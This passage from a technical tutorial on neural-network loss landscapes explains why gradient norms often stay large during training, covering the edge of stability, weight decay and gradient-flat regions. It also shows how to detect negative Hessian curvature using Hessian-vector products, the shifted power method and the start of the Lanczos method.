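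Replacing H by H + δI, with δ larger than −λ_min, makes every term finite and positive, but the result depends on δ. In the example, δ = 1.1 gives 0.052 and δ = 2 gives 0.007. Anyone who reports such a figure should report δ with it.

The first section's threshold for proving that a minimum lies nearby depends on how fast the Hessian changes. This rate is seldom known, so most published thresholds are conventions. The studies of small networks described below used gradient-norm cutoffs that differ by a factor of 100, and the choice affected their conclusions.

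### Large networks whose loss settles while the gradient does not

Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary training reaches a stationary point. They trained ResNet-101, an image classifier with 101 layers, on ImageNet for 90 epochs with the standard schedule, in which the learning rate starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold every 30 epochs. Within each period of constant learning rate, the training loss levelled off, the gradient norm stayed roughly unchanged, and the noise between batches grew.

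They then tested several possible reasons why the gradient norm had not approached zero. They repeated the training with constant learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 to check whether the rate had been too high. The gradient norm did not approach zero in any of these runs, and the lower rates gave larger norms, more noise and higher curvature. They also continued the run at 0.01 to 300 epochs to check whether 90 had been too few. The loss fell considerably, but the gradient norm did not, remaining at roughly 0.6 or more. Estimation error was not the cause either, since the estimate had already levelled off at the sample sizes they used.

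Finally, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the choice of task or the kinks in the ReLU activation kept the gradient norm away from zero. They trained Transformer-XL, a language model, on WikiText-103, a corpus of Wikipedia articles. The model had four attention layers, and the learning rate either decreased smoothly from 0.00025 on a cosine schedule or stayed constant at 0.00005, 0.0001 or 0.00025. The gradient norm again stayed away from zero, even more clearly than on ImageNet, even though, as they point out, this model is differentiable.

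Weight decay can hardly account for the whole effect. It does keep the gradient norm of the plain loss, which is what they measured, above zero even at a minimum of the penalised loss. But with a decay coefficient of 0.0001, the weight vector would need a norm of 4,000 to balance a gradient norm of 0.4.

The exception was CIFAR-10, where a residual network trained for 200 epochs, with tenfold drops in the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150, reached a gradient norm near zero because it could fit its training set. For cross-entropy, the derivative of an example's loss with respect to the network's outputs has a length of at most √2(1 − p), where p is the probability assigned to the correct label. Since 1 − p is never more than the loss, −log p, a training loss near zero forces the gradient toward zero as long as the outputs do not become extremely sensitive to the weights. Results from small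 image datasets are therefore weak evidence about the gradient norm of a large model that cannot fit all its data. A vanishing gradient on CIFAR-10 also does not prove that there is a minimum, because cross-entropy without a penalty may have none.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate how the loss can settle without a stationary point by running gradient descent on

f(θ₁, θ₂) = 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂.

The curvature of this function never exceeds 100, so theory guarantees convergence to a stationary point for step sizes below 2/100 = 0.02. With a step size of 0.01, the weights quickly reached a point with zero gradient. With 0.04, they kept jumping among a few points for the last 500 of 2,000 steps. The loss and the gradient norm, averaged over time, both converged, but the average gradient norm stayed well above zero.

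Near a minimum of this function both curvatures are 100, so each update with a step size of 0.04 multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − 0.04 × 100 = −3. The weights overshoot and land three times as far away on the other side. Farther out the function is less curved, which keeps the jumps bounded.

### The balance between progress and overshooting

A short calculation shows when a nonzero gradient stops lowering the loss. Let η be the learning rate and g̃ the gradient of a random batch. To second order, one step of SGD changes the loss on average by

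−η‖g‖² + ½η² E[g̃ᵀHg̃].

The first term is the decrease in loss from moving downhill, and the second is the increase from overshooting in curved directions. They cancel when ‖g‖² = ½η E[g̃ᵀHg̃]. Zhang and colleagues derive a similar relation without the constant factor, and describe their argument as heuristic. With the earlier values of 0.4, 10 and 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, an average curvature of about 5.8 along the steps is enough to keep the loss constant.

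Lowering the learning rate η would shrink the gradient if everything else stayed the same, but in the experiments the noise and the curvature rose. This probably explains why lower learning rates did not help.

With no noise, g̃ equals g, and the balance requires the curvature along the gradient to be exactly 2/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that during full-batch gradient descent, λ_max tends to rise until it reaches 2/η. It then stays at or just above that value, while the loss fluctuates over short periods but continues to fall over long ones. They call this regime the edge of stability.

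The threshold comes from how gradient descent behaves on a quadratic function. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the distance from the lowest point by 1 − ηλ. For λ = 20, a step size of 0.09 gives a factor of −0.8, so the oscillation dies out, while a step size of 0.11 gives −1.2, so it grows without limit. On a real network, the growth stops. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis, 2026) summarises and extends an explanation by Damian and colleagues, who attribute this to the third derivatives of the loss. As the oscillation widens, these derivatives push the weights toward regions of lower λ_max until the oscillation shrinks, after which λ_max begins to rise again.

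The oscillation can dominate the gradient norm. A displacement x along the top eigenvector contributes λ_max·x to the gradient, or about 2x/η. In one of the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, η was 0.01, so the threshold 2/η was 200. A displacement of 0.01 would then produce a gradient of 2 while raising the loss by only 0.01. Such a gradient shows that the optimiser is oscillating across a valley, but gives little information about the slope along the valley floor.

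With small batches, λ_max settles below 2/η, so a reading below the threshold does not show that the oscillation has stopped. Liao and colleagues derive a gap of

ηβσᵤ²/(4α),

where σᵤ² is the variance of the gradient noise along the top eigenvector, α is the rate at which training pushes λ_max up, and β is the strength of the restoring effect. The predicted gap matched their measurements on several kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10.

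### Recent measurements in language models

Measurements at larger scale are recent. Cai, Huang and colleagues (*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, 2026) examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs of language models with 43 to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its second-order approximation, added just enough upward curvature to cancel the negative curvature (discussed in a later section), and simulated the optimiser at a range of learning rates. If the simulated weights began to diverge at a learning rate close to the one used in training, they counted the checkpoint as being at the edge of stability.

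Many checkpoints were at the edge of stability. But below a certain batch size, the simulations stayed bounded at every learning rate tested. A large enough drop in the learning rate also moved training away from the edge for the rest of the run, though training sometimes returned to it after smaller drops. The edge of stability is therefore a plausible reason for a large gradient in the middle of a run, but a less plausible one at the end of a long learning rate decay.

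At the end of such a run, a different effect can raise the norm. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, describes a language model with 120 million weights, trained on 200 billion tokens (word pieces), whose gradient norm more than doubled late in training. Defazio traces the increase to the balance described in the previous section, in which SGD steps lengthen the weights x before a normalisation layer and weight decay shortens them. The two effects cancel when

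‖g̃‖/‖x‖ = √(2c/η),

with c the decay coefficient. As the schedule lowers η toward zero, the balanced ratio rises. A hundredfold drop in the learning rate raises it tenfold, although the actual ratio lags behind because the weights now move slowly. A version of AdamW that lowers the decay along with the learning rate removed most of the increase, and the loss was lower as well.

Weight decay also affected the gradient norm in other experiments. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), a decay coefficient of 0.5 made gradient norms rise dramatically toward the end of training, while norms in runs without decay were lower and flatter. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) reports a norm that more than doubled with a coefficient of 0.05 but was steadier with 0.002.

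The formula applies to batch gradients, and Defazio notes that noise and the scale set by normalisation layers dominate these gradients in language-model training. A rise or fall in the logged norm is therefore poor evidence of whether the weights are moving away from a stationary point or towards one.

### Small gradients far from any stationary point

A gradient can be large for uninteresting reasons, but it is also a mistake to treat a small gradient as evidence that a stationary point is nearby. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020) show how this can happen in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*. They call a point gradient-flat if the Hessian times the gradient is zero (Hg = 0). Every stationary point is gradient-flat because g = 0 there, but so is any point with a nonzero gradient that does not change, to first order, as one moves in the gradient's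 direction.

Such points trap algorithms that search for stationary points by making the gradient smaller. The function ½‖g‖² has the gradient Hg, which vanishes at every gradient-flat point, so a search that follows it downhill can stop there. Newton's method solves Hp = −g for a step p, and this equation has no solution when g is nonzero and Hg = 0. Their example is

f(x, y) = ¼x⁴ − 3x² + 9x + 0.9y⁴ + 5y² + 40.

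The only stationary point of f is its minimum at (−3, 0), where f = 6.25. At (√2, 0), where f = 47.7, the second derivative in x is zero and the gradient norm has a local minimum of 3.34. Some runs of a practical Newton method ended at this point. On a plot with a linear scale, their gradient norms would appear to have converged to zero, because the norms started orders of magnitude higher.

To see whether this happens on neural networks, Frye and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, using full-batch gradient descent. The network had two small hidden layers and smooth activations, and the data were 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, reduced to 4 by 4 pixels. They then ran 100 searches from points reached during training, each for 500 iterations, with Newton-MR, a Newton method described below.

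They counted a result as a likely stationary point if its squared gradient norm was below 10⁻¹⁰ (a norm below 10⁻⁵). They chose this cutoff using a linear autoencoder, whose stationary points are known from theory. On that network, it gave the correct relation between the loss and the fraction of negative eigenvalues, while a cutoff of 10⁻² gave a badly wrong one.

Only 14% of the searches on the nonlinear network met the cutoff. Another 28% ended in a gradient-flat region with a larger gradient, and the remaining 58% did neither. In 99 of the 100 searches, at least half of the gradient, by the measure used, lay in directions of almost no curvature at some point during the search.

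One search ended at an almost exactly gradient-flat point with a squared gradient norm of 0.00002. The norm itself was about 0.0045, lower than any reached while training the network, so the point would have passed as stationary under a threshold of 0.01. The networks were tiny, but the authors expect more gradient-flatness in larger ones because their Hessians have even more near-zero eigenvalues.

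If ‖Hg‖/(λ_max‖g‖) is close to zero, the gradient lies almost entirely in flat directions, and its small norm is weak evidence that a stationary point is nearby. Computing Hg takes one Hessian-vector product, which standard software can do without forming H. For large networks, Frye and colleagues suggest the curvature along the gradient, gᵀHg/‖g‖², which takes the same amount of computation. However, this curvature can be zero merely because positive and negative curvatures cancel, which cannot happen with ‖Hg‖.

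### What remains of the 2014 evidence

These findings matter for a much-cited argument about training in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014). In that paper, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues extended the work of Pascanu and colleagues described at the start of the first section. They started from a result in statistical physics that, for certain random functions of many variables, stationary points with high values almost always have many negative Hessian eigenvalues, so local minima are nearly as low as the global minimum. To test whether neural networks behave the same way, they ran Newton's method from points on training paths and from random weights, using small networks and shrunken images. The fraction of negative eigenvalues at the resulting points rose with the error, as expected from the theory.

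However, they reported no cutoff for the gradient norm. Frye and colleagues found the same rising relation at points that were mostly not stationary. Their few likely stationary points instead all had few negative eigenvalues and the same loss as a network whose weights are all zero. Pennington and Bahri later reported a cutoff of 10⁻⁶ for the squared norm, but this is in the middle of the range of values at which the searches by Frye and colleagues failed. In the dissertation *Finding Critical and Gradient-Flat Points of Deep Neural Network Loss Functions*, Frye (2020) concludes that the famous results "need an asterisk".

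This is a strong reason for doubt but not a refutation. Frye and colleagues could not repeat the 2014 experiments exactly because the paper gave too little detail. They inferred from a plot of a related algorithm that the gradients in those experiments were probably still large. They also say their results do not rule out the hypothesis that training avoids bad minima.

Part of the 2014 evidence does not depend on stationarity. When SGD stalled on a deep autoencoder at an error of 1.0, Dauphin and colleagues continued with a method designed to escape saddle points and reached 0.57. A lower error was therefore reachable from the plateau, whether or not there was a saddle point near it.

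### Lowering the gradient before the test

If the gradient is too large, one can try to move the weights to a nearby stationary point before measuring λ_min. The result then applies to the new point, so a report should state how far the weights moved and how much the loss changed.

The cheapest method is to continue training with a lower learning rate. On the quadratic loss ½λw², with gradient noise of standard deviation s, SGD settles into fluctuations whose typical gradient is

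s√(ηλ/(2 − ηλ)).

For λ = s = 1, this is 0.23 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.022 at 0.001. Real networks can respond less well to a lower learning rate. When Cohen and colleagues cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 at the edge of stability, λ_max immediately began to rise and kept rising until it reached the new threshold, 2/η = 300. The learning rate therefore has to drop enough for λ_max to stay clear of 2/η, and one should measure the full gradient afterwards to check that the drop worked.

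Full-batch gradient descent removes the noise. With η below 2/λ_max, the oscillation along the top eigenvector dies out, but the gradient shrinks very slowly along flat directions. If λ_max = 200 and η = 0.005, the gradient component along a direction with curvature 0.01 takes about 20,000 steps to shrink by a factor of e, and each step is a full pass over the data. Near a saddle point, the gradient norm falls at first and then grows again as the weights escape along directions of negative curvature, so a single low reading is no reason to stop if the aim is a minimum.

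Newton-type methods divide each component of the gradient by its eigenvalue, so flat directions no longer hold them up. Frye builds Newton-MR from two nested problems:

1. Find a step p that makes ‖Hp + g‖ as small as possible, using only Hessian-vector products.
2. Try a step along p, and shorten it until the gradient norm at the new point has fallen enough.

The method repeats both steps until the gradient norm is below the cutoff. Convergence suddenly speeds up near a stationary point with an invertible Hessian, and on the linear autoencoder the squared gradient norm fell below 10⁻³⁰. If convergence never speeds up, the search has probably not found a stationary point. Gradient descent on ‖g‖² avoids the inner problem but is slower, because it roughly squares the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature. It can also stop at gradient-flat points.

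Dauphin and colleagues point out that when Newton's method divides by a negative eigenvalue, it reverses the step along the corresponding eigenvector. Saddle points therefore attract the method, and a run that was moving past a saddle could end exactly on it. Their saddle-free Newton method divides by the absolute values of the eigenvalues instead, so it continues downhill. This makes it better suited to searching for a minimum, while plain Newton steps suit finding out what kind of stationary point is nearby.

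In large networks, the amount of computation required limits both. Frye and colleagues allowed as many inner iterations as the network had weights, and shrank their images to keep the number of weights small. With millions of weights, it is only practical to solve each step roughly, so learning-rate decay and full-batch descent are the usual choices.

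## Finding the smallest eigenvalue with the shifted power method

Once the gradient norm is small enough, the next step is to measure λ_min, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian H. Forming H in full is impractical for all but tiny networks. With a million weights it has 10¹² entries, or four terabytes in single precision. The power method avoids forming H because it needs only products of H with a vector, and each product takes about as much computation as a few gradients.

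### Multiplying by the Hessian without forming it

Let g be the gradient and v a fixed vector. The inner product gᵀv is a single number that depends on the weights, so software can differentiate it just as it differentiates a loss. Its derivative with respect to weight j is the sum of vᵢ ∂gᵢ/∂θⱼ over all i, which is the j-th entry of Hv. Therefore

∇(gᵀv) = Hv.

In the two-weight network with target 1, v = (1, 1) gives gᵀv = (wa − 1)(w + a). Its derivatives with respect to w and a are both −1 at the origin, so Hv = (−1, −1) = −v. This matches the eigenvalue of −1 from the first section for this direction.

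Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, derived the product differently. Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v, so one can differentiate each line of any program that computes the gradient in that direction. The new program computes Hv exactly, apart from rounding, and takes about as much computation as the gradient. Werbos had already found the same algorithm for ordinary networks in 1988.

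Standard software now does this automatically. A benchmark on ICLR Blogposts timed Hessian-vector products for two transformers and a 34-layer image classifier. With the JAX library, one product took two to three times as long as a gradient. With PyTorch, it took four to five times as long on the transformers. Overall, the benchmark estimates that a product takes two to four times as long as a gradient and uses two to three times as much memory. Cai and colleagues reach a similar figure by counting operations. A linear layer needs three large matrix multiplications for a gradient and about nine for Hv, so a product takes about as much computation as three gradients.

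The alternative is to compute the gradient at two nearby points and take a central difference:

Hv ≈ (g(θ + εv) − g(θ − εv)) / (2ε).

This takes two gradient evaluations and little extra memory. It also works with existing training code for models that are too large for one processor, which is why Granziol and Juarev (2026) chose it in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*.

### The step size and the error of a central difference

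A central difference has two sources of error. The Taylor expansion leaves an error of ε²T/6, where T is the length of a vector of fourth derivatives of the loss. Rounding adds an error of about δG/ε, where δ is the relative precision of the number format and G is the gradient norm. A large step makes the first error worse and a small step makes the second worse. According to Granziol and Juarev, the best compromise is roughly

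ε ≈ (δG/T)^(1/3),

which leaves an error of order δ^(2/3) G^(2/3) T^(1/3). They give typical values for float32, the usual 32-bit format, and for bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training large models. The values correspond to G and T of about 1.

| Format | Relative precision δ | Best step ε | Typical error in Hv |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0.00000012 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| bfloat16 | 0.0039 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

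If the gradient at θ is already known, the one-sided difference (g(θ + εv) − g(θ))/ε saves one gradient evaluation. But its Taylor error is proportional to ε instead of ε², so it is much less accurate at the same step size.

The recommended step sizes did not fully agree with Granziol and Juarev's own experiments. They tested Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights, whose Hessian has a few eigenvalues much larger than the rest. These large eigenvalues were clearly visible only for ε between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and 0.01, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

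Rounding in the weights may explain the failure at the smallest step. Pearlmutter warned that adding a tiny εv to much larger weights loses precision, but the formula above accounts only for rounding in the gradients. A unit vector with 160 million entries has a typical entry of 0.00008, so with ε = 0.00001 the typical change in a weight is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Neighbouring float32 numbers near 0.02 are 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so a weight of that size usually rounds back to its old value.

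The problem is much worse in bfloat16, where neighbouring numbers near 0.02 are 0.00012 apart, but even the recommended step of 0.1 changes a typical weight by only 0.000008. Running the whole check in float32, including the gradient evaluations, is therefore safer. It also helps to compute Hv with several values of ε and choose one from a range where the result hardly changes.

For ReLU networks, automatic differentiation and central differences can disagree even without rounding. A central difference equals the average of Hv along the segment from θ − εv to θ + εv, including the jumps in slope at any kinks in between. For the second section's example, the average of |w − t| over many examples, automatic differentiation returns a curvature of 0, while a central difference that spans many kinks returns very nearly 1. Granziol and Juarev prove a similar averaging formula for second differences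 of the loss, and argue that averaging removes fine ripples without changing the large-scale shape. Automatic differentiation is more useful for studying the smooth piece around the weights, and a central difference is more useful for studying the loss over a distance of ε. The report of a check should give the method and, for differences, ε.

### Two tests of the implementation

Mistakes in this code are easy to make and can go unnoticed, because a wrong product still gives plausible eigenvalues. Two tests catch most of them.

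Since H is symmetric, uᵀHv = vᵀHu for any vectors u and v. The first test is to draw u and v at random, compute Hu and Hv, and compare uᵀHv with vᵀHu. A large relative difference often means that Hu and Hv were computed with different batches or dropout patterns, or that ε is badly chosen.

Some errors preserve symmetry, such as dropping a factor of two or multiplying by the Gauss–Newton matrix instead of the Hessian. The Gauss–Newton matrix is a common approximation to the Hessian that leaves out the second derivatives of the network's outputs. With squared error or cross-entropy, it has no negative eigenvalues, so a check that uses it by mistake can never detect a saddle.

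The second test catches such errors by comparing the code with the full Hessian of a tiny model. If v has one entry equal to 1 and the rest 0, Hv is a column of H, so a network with 300 weights needs 300 products to give the whole Hessian. One can check this matrix against second differences of the loss, which do not depend on the gradient code. A standard eigenvalue routine then gives the true λ_min, and the power method should find the same value. The two-weight network can also be used to test the power method, because its λ_min is known to be −1 at the origin and 0 at (1, 1).

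### From plain power iteration to the shifted method

The power method, which *Iterative Methods for Eigenvalue Problems* attributes to von Mises, repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix and rescales the result. Each multiplication scales the vector's component along an eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so the component whose eigenvalue has the largest absolute value grows fastest and eventually dominates.

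For neural networks, the Hessian eigenvalue of largest magnitude is usually λ_max. In *There is a Singularity in the Loss Landscape*, Lowell (2022) used power iteration to find the largest eigenvalues for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, and reports that the positive ones were always larger in magnitude than the negative ones. Cai and colleagues measured the saddleness of language models, which is the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue divided by the largest positive one. It was at most about 0.1 after the early warm-up phase.

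To find λ_min, one subtracts a number c from every eigenvalue by iterating on H − cI, which has the same eigenvectors as H. If c = λ_max, the largest eigenvalue becomes 0 and all smaller ones become negative. λ_min is now the farthest from zero, so the iteration converges to its eigenvector. The full procedure is:

1. Draw a vector of independent, normally distributed random numbers and divide it by its length. Call the result v.
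2. Compute w = Hv, the Rayleigh quotient μ = vᵀw and the residual r = ‖w − μv‖. Then replace v by w/‖w‖. Repeat until μ has settled and r is small compared with |μ|.
3. If μ is negative, it is the estimate of λ_min, and the procedure ends here. If μ is positive, it is the estimate of λ_max. Set c = μ.
4. Draw a new random unit vector v.
5. Compute w, μ and r as in step 2, but replace v by (w − cv)/‖w − cv‖. Repeat.
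6. Stop when μ is negative by more than the numerical error, if only the sign matters. Otherwise continue until r is small enough and the number of steps has reached a minimum chosen in advance.

Step 4 needs a new random vector because the old one points almost exactly along the eigenvector of λ_max, which is perpendicular to the eigenvector of λ_min.

The iteration finds the eigenvalue λ_min − c of H − cI, and adding c back gives λ_min. Step 5 instead computes μ as vᵀHv, which gives λ_min directly and avoids a loss of precision. For example, if λ_min is −0.1 and c is 10, the shifted eigenvalue is −10.1, which bfloat16 rounds to −10.125. Adding c back would then give −0.125 instead of −0.1.

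Plain iteration fails if the largest positive and most negative eigenvalues have the same absolute value, as at the origin of the two-weight network. Starting from (1, 0), it moves to (0, −1) and then back to (1, 0). The Rayleigh quotient stays at 0, which is not an eigenvalue, but the residual of 1 shows the failure. With c = 1, a single shifted step gives the direction (1, 1) and the correct smallest eigenvalue, −1.

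The method is still in use. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, computed Hessian eigenvalues by power iteration with Hessian-vector products. According to Netlib, a repository of mathematical software, a related shifted method is simple and stable and needs little computation per iteration, but setting the shift requires bounds on the eigenvalues.

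### How fast it converges

Let λ₁ = λ_min, λ₂ and so on be the eigenvalues in increasing order, and let aᵢ be the component of the starting vector along the i-th eigenvector. One shifted step multiplies aᵢ by λᵢ − c, and rescaling does not change the proportions between components. After k steps, the size of the i-th component relative to the first is therefore

|aᵢ/a₁| · (|λᵢ − c| / |λ₁ − c|)^k.

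With c = λ_max, the component along the eigenvector of λ₂ is the slowest to die out. Each step multiplies its relative size by the convergence ratio

(c − λ₂)/(c − λ_min) = 1 − (λ₂ − λ_min)/(c − λ_min).

Shrinking this component by a factor of e takes about (c − λ_min)/(λ₂ − λ_min) steps. In a neural network, λ_max is often far larger than the gap between the two smallest eigenvalues, so convergence is slow.

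A smaller shift c speeds up the method by reducing c − λ_min. The eigenvalue λ_min remains the farthest from c as long as c is above the midpoint of the spectrum, (λ_max + λ_min)/2. When λ_min is negative but small, this midpoint is just below λ_max/2, so setting c to λ_max/2 instead of λ_max almost halves c − λ_min and the number of steps.

The method finds the wrong eigenvalue if c is below the midpoint between λ_min and λ_max. Suppose λ_max = 10 and λ_min = −0.1, so the midpoint is 4.95. If step 2 stops too early and estimates λ_max as 9.8, then c is half of that, 4.9. Now λ_max is 5.1 away from c and λ_min is only 5.0 away, so the iteration converges to +10. Stopping early can only underestimate λ_max, because the Rayleigh quotient can't exceed it.

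By contrast, if c is the full estimate of λ_max, the iteration still finds the smallest eigenvalue when the estimate is almost 50% too low. Setting c to 0.6 times the estimate is a reasonable compromise. In this example, it works with an estimate up to 17% too low and, if the other eigenvalues are close to zero, takes about 40% fewer steps than using the full estimate.

### A worked example with a million weights

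Suppose a network has a million weights, and its Hessian has one eigenvalue of 10, one of −0.1, and the rest equal to 0.01. The negative eigenvalue means the network is not at a local minimum, and the shifted power method with c = 10 should find that eigenvalue.

A random unit vector with n entries typically has a component of about 1/√n along any given direction. The starting vector therefore has a component of about 0.001 along the eigenvector of λ_min, and almost all of its length lies in the bulk. The first step removes the component along the eigenvector of λ_max, because its shifted eigenvalue is 0. Each step multiplies the size of the bulk components by 9.99 and the size of the λ_min component by 10.1.

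Let t be the size of the λ_min component divided by that of the whole bulk component. After k steps,

t = 0.001 × (10.1/9.99)^k,

so t grows by only about 1.1% per step. The Rayleigh quotient and the residual are

μ = (0.01 − 0.1t²)/(1 + t²) and r = 0.11t/(1 + t²).

| Steps | t | Rayleigh quotient μ | Residual r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.003 | +0.0100 | 0.0003 |
| 300 | 0.027 | +0.0099 | 0.003 |
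| 500 | 0.24 | +0.004 | 0.025 |
| 700 | 2.1 | −0.080 | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 57 | −0.100 | 0.002 |

After 100 steps, the result looks converged because the Rayleigh quotient has barely changed since the start and the residual is only 3% of it. Anyone who stopped here would report a λ_min of +0.01 and conclude that the network was at a strict local minimum. The common rule of stopping when μ changes by less than 0.1% in one step would have ended the iteration even sooner.

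The Rayleigh quotient μ becomes negative only at step 526. The residual r rises to a peak of 0.055 around step 631, then falls as the vector settles on the correct eigenvector. A rising residual therefore suggests that the iteration is moving from one eigenvalue to another, so it is worth recording both μ and r at every step.

With c = 5 instead of 10, the method reaches −0.100 after about 500 steps. Negative eigenvalues close to zero are the hardest to find. If λ_min were −0.01 instead of −0.1, the Rayleigh quotient would stay positive for about 3,450 steps with c = 10.

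*Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019), whose check a later section examines, used 500 iterations of the power method on a shifted Hessian. That would not have been enough to find the negative eigenvalue in the example with c = 10. Whether it was enough for the networks in that study depends on the spectra of their Hessians and on the shift.

The method is also slow. If each Hessian-vector product takes as long as two to four gradients, 1,000 steps over the full training set take as long as 2,000 to 4,000 epochs of training. For a network trained for 200 epochs, the check would take 10 to 20 times as long as the training. This is a strong reason to use less data, fewer steps, or the Lanczos method described in the next section.

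In a real network, the bulk eigenvalues are spread out, and several eigenvalues may lie close to λ_min. This slows the convergence of the vector but has little effect on the accuracy of the estimate of λ_min. Suppose λ_min is −0.1 and there is a second eigenvalue at −0.099. The ratio of the vector's components along the two eigenvectors would take about 10,000 steps to change by a factor of e. But any mixture of the two eigenvectors has a Rayleigh quotient between −0.1 and −0.099, so the estimate would be within 1% of the right value much earlier. The next section gives bounds that do not depend on the gap between eigenvalues.

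### Why a negative value is conclusive and a positive one is not

For a unit vector v with components aᵢ along the eigenvectors,

vᵀHv = Σ aᵢ²λᵢ.

The squares aᵢ² add up to 1, so the Rayleigh quotient is a weighted average of the eigenvalues and cannot be lower than λ_min. If the quotient is negative, λ_min is at least as negative, so the network is not at a local minimum.

This conclusion does not require convergence. After 700 steps in the example, the residual is large and the vector is still a mixture of eigenvectors, but the Rayleigh quotient of −0.080 already proves that λ_min is at most −0.080. The iteration can therefore stop as soon as the Rayleigh quotient is clearly negative.

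"Clearly negative" means by more than the numerical error. If the computed product is Hv + e, the Rayleigh quotient is off by vᵀe, which is at most ‖e‖. With the typical errors given above, a value of −0.001 is conclusive in float32 but not in bfloat16. A further check uses only the loss. For a small distance s,

L(θ + sv) + L(θ − sv) − 2L(θ) ≈ s²vᵀHv.

With s = 0.1 and a Rayleigh quotient of −0.08, the left-hand side should be about −0.0008, which float32 can resolve for a loss of typical size. Agreement between the two values rules out most errors in the Hessian code, but both values apply only to the loss and data being tested.

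A positive Rayleigh quotient shows only that the curvature along v is positive. Other directions may still have negative curvature, as they do after 100 steps in the example. Even in exact arithmetic, the iteration can fail to find negative curvature from some starting vectors, no matter how long it runs. At the point (0.1, −0.1) of the two-weight network, the gradient points along (1, −1), where the curvature is +1.03. The negative curvature of −1.01 is along the perpendicular direction (1, 1), so an iteration that starts from the gradient would never leave the direction (1, −1).

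A random starting vector is very unlikely to have no overlap with the eigenvector of λ_min. Cai and colleagues use a new batch at every step and start from the optimiser's momentum, a running average of recent gradients, instead of a random vector. Their theorem guarantees accuracy on the assumption that the momentum has some overlap with that eigenvector, but it does not prove this assumption.

### What the residual guarantees

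The residual r = ‖Hv − μv‖ measures how far v is from being an exact eigenvector. Written in terms of the components aᵢ, its square is

r² = Σ aᵢ²(λᵢ − μ)².

This is a weighted average of the squared distances from μ to the eigenvalues, so at least one eigenvalue lies within r of μ. The bound holds for every symmetric matrix, and we can use it without knowing the other eigenvalues.

After 100 steps in the example, the residual implies that some eigenvalue lies within 0.0003 of +0.0100. That eigenvalue is part of the bulk at 0.01, not λ_min. After 1,000 steps, the residual implies that an eigenvalue lies between −0.102 and −0.098. In this example that eigenvalue is λ_min, but neither the residual nor the Rayleigh quotient can rule out a lower one.

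If all other eigenvalues are at least δ away from μ, the error of μ is at most r²/δ, which is usually much smaller than r. For δ = 0.11 and the residual after 1,000 steps, this bound is 0.00003. The power method does not measure δ, so using the sharper bound requires knowing the spectrum from another source.

Numerical error also limits how small a residual can reliably get. If the error in Hv has length 0.01, as is typical for central differences in bfloat16, a computed residual of 0.001 is no more informative than one of 0.01. When the computed residual levels off near the size of this error, further steps will not improve it.

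### How many steps make a positive result informative

A positive result is more informative if the method ran long enough to find a negative eigenvalue of a given size. Suppose the Hessian has an eigenvalue of −γ and the other eigenvalues that matter are close to zero. Each step then multiplies the relative size of the corresponding component by about 1 + γ/c. If the starting vector has an overlap of a, this component becomes as large as all the others together after about

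k ≈ (c/γ) · ln(1/a)

steps, when γ is much smaller than c. At that point the Rayleigh quotient is roughly −γ/2. For a typical random start, a is 1/√n, so the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights. The table gives approximate values for c = λ_max.

| γ as a fraction of λ_max | Steps for a million weights | Steps for a billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70 | 110 |
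| 0.01 | 700 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 7,000 | 10,000 |

The formula can also be used to calculate how negative an eigenvalue must be for a given number of steps to detect it. With a million weights and c = 10, 500 steps would normally reveal an eigenvalue of about −0.14 or lower. A positive result after 500 steps is good evidence against such an eigenvalue, but weak evidence against one at −0.1. Readers can calculate this limit if a report gives c, the number of weights and the number of steps.

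The overlap of a random start varies between draws, and in about 8% of them it is less than a tenth of its typical size. For a million weights, a start with exactly a tenth of the typical overlap needs about a third more steps. The probability that three independent starts all have less than a tenth of the typical overlap is about 0.05%.

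## Lanczos and other ways to find negative curvature

Each step of the shifted power method multiplies the latest vector by the Hessian H and keeps only the result, although the earlier vectors also carry information about the eigenvalues. The Lanczos method combines the products from all steps, so it needs far fewer of them, and it estimates both λ_min and λ_max in the same run.

### One run, step by step

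1. Draw a random unit vector v₁, as for the power method.
2. At step k, compute Hv_k and the Rayleigh quotient α_k = v_kᵀHv_k.
3. Subtract the components along the two latest vectors: u = Hv_k − α_k v_k − β_{k−1}v_{k−1}. (The last term is absent at the first step.)
4. Set β_k = ‖u‖ and v_{k+1} = u/β_k, and return to step 2.
5. After k steps, put α₁ to α_k on the diagonal of a k-by-k matrix T, put β₁ to β_{k−1} on both sides of the diagonal, and fill the rest with zeros. Compute the eigenvalues of T, called Ritz values. The smallest estimates λ_min and the largest estimates λ_max.

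Step 3 makes v_{k+1} perpendicular to all the earlier vectors, even though it subtracts only two components. The component of Hv_k along an older vector v_j is v_jᵀHv_k, which equals (Hv_j)ᵀv_k because H is symmetric. By construction, Hv_j is a combination of v₁ to v_{j+1}, and v_k is perpendicular to all of these, so the component is already zero.

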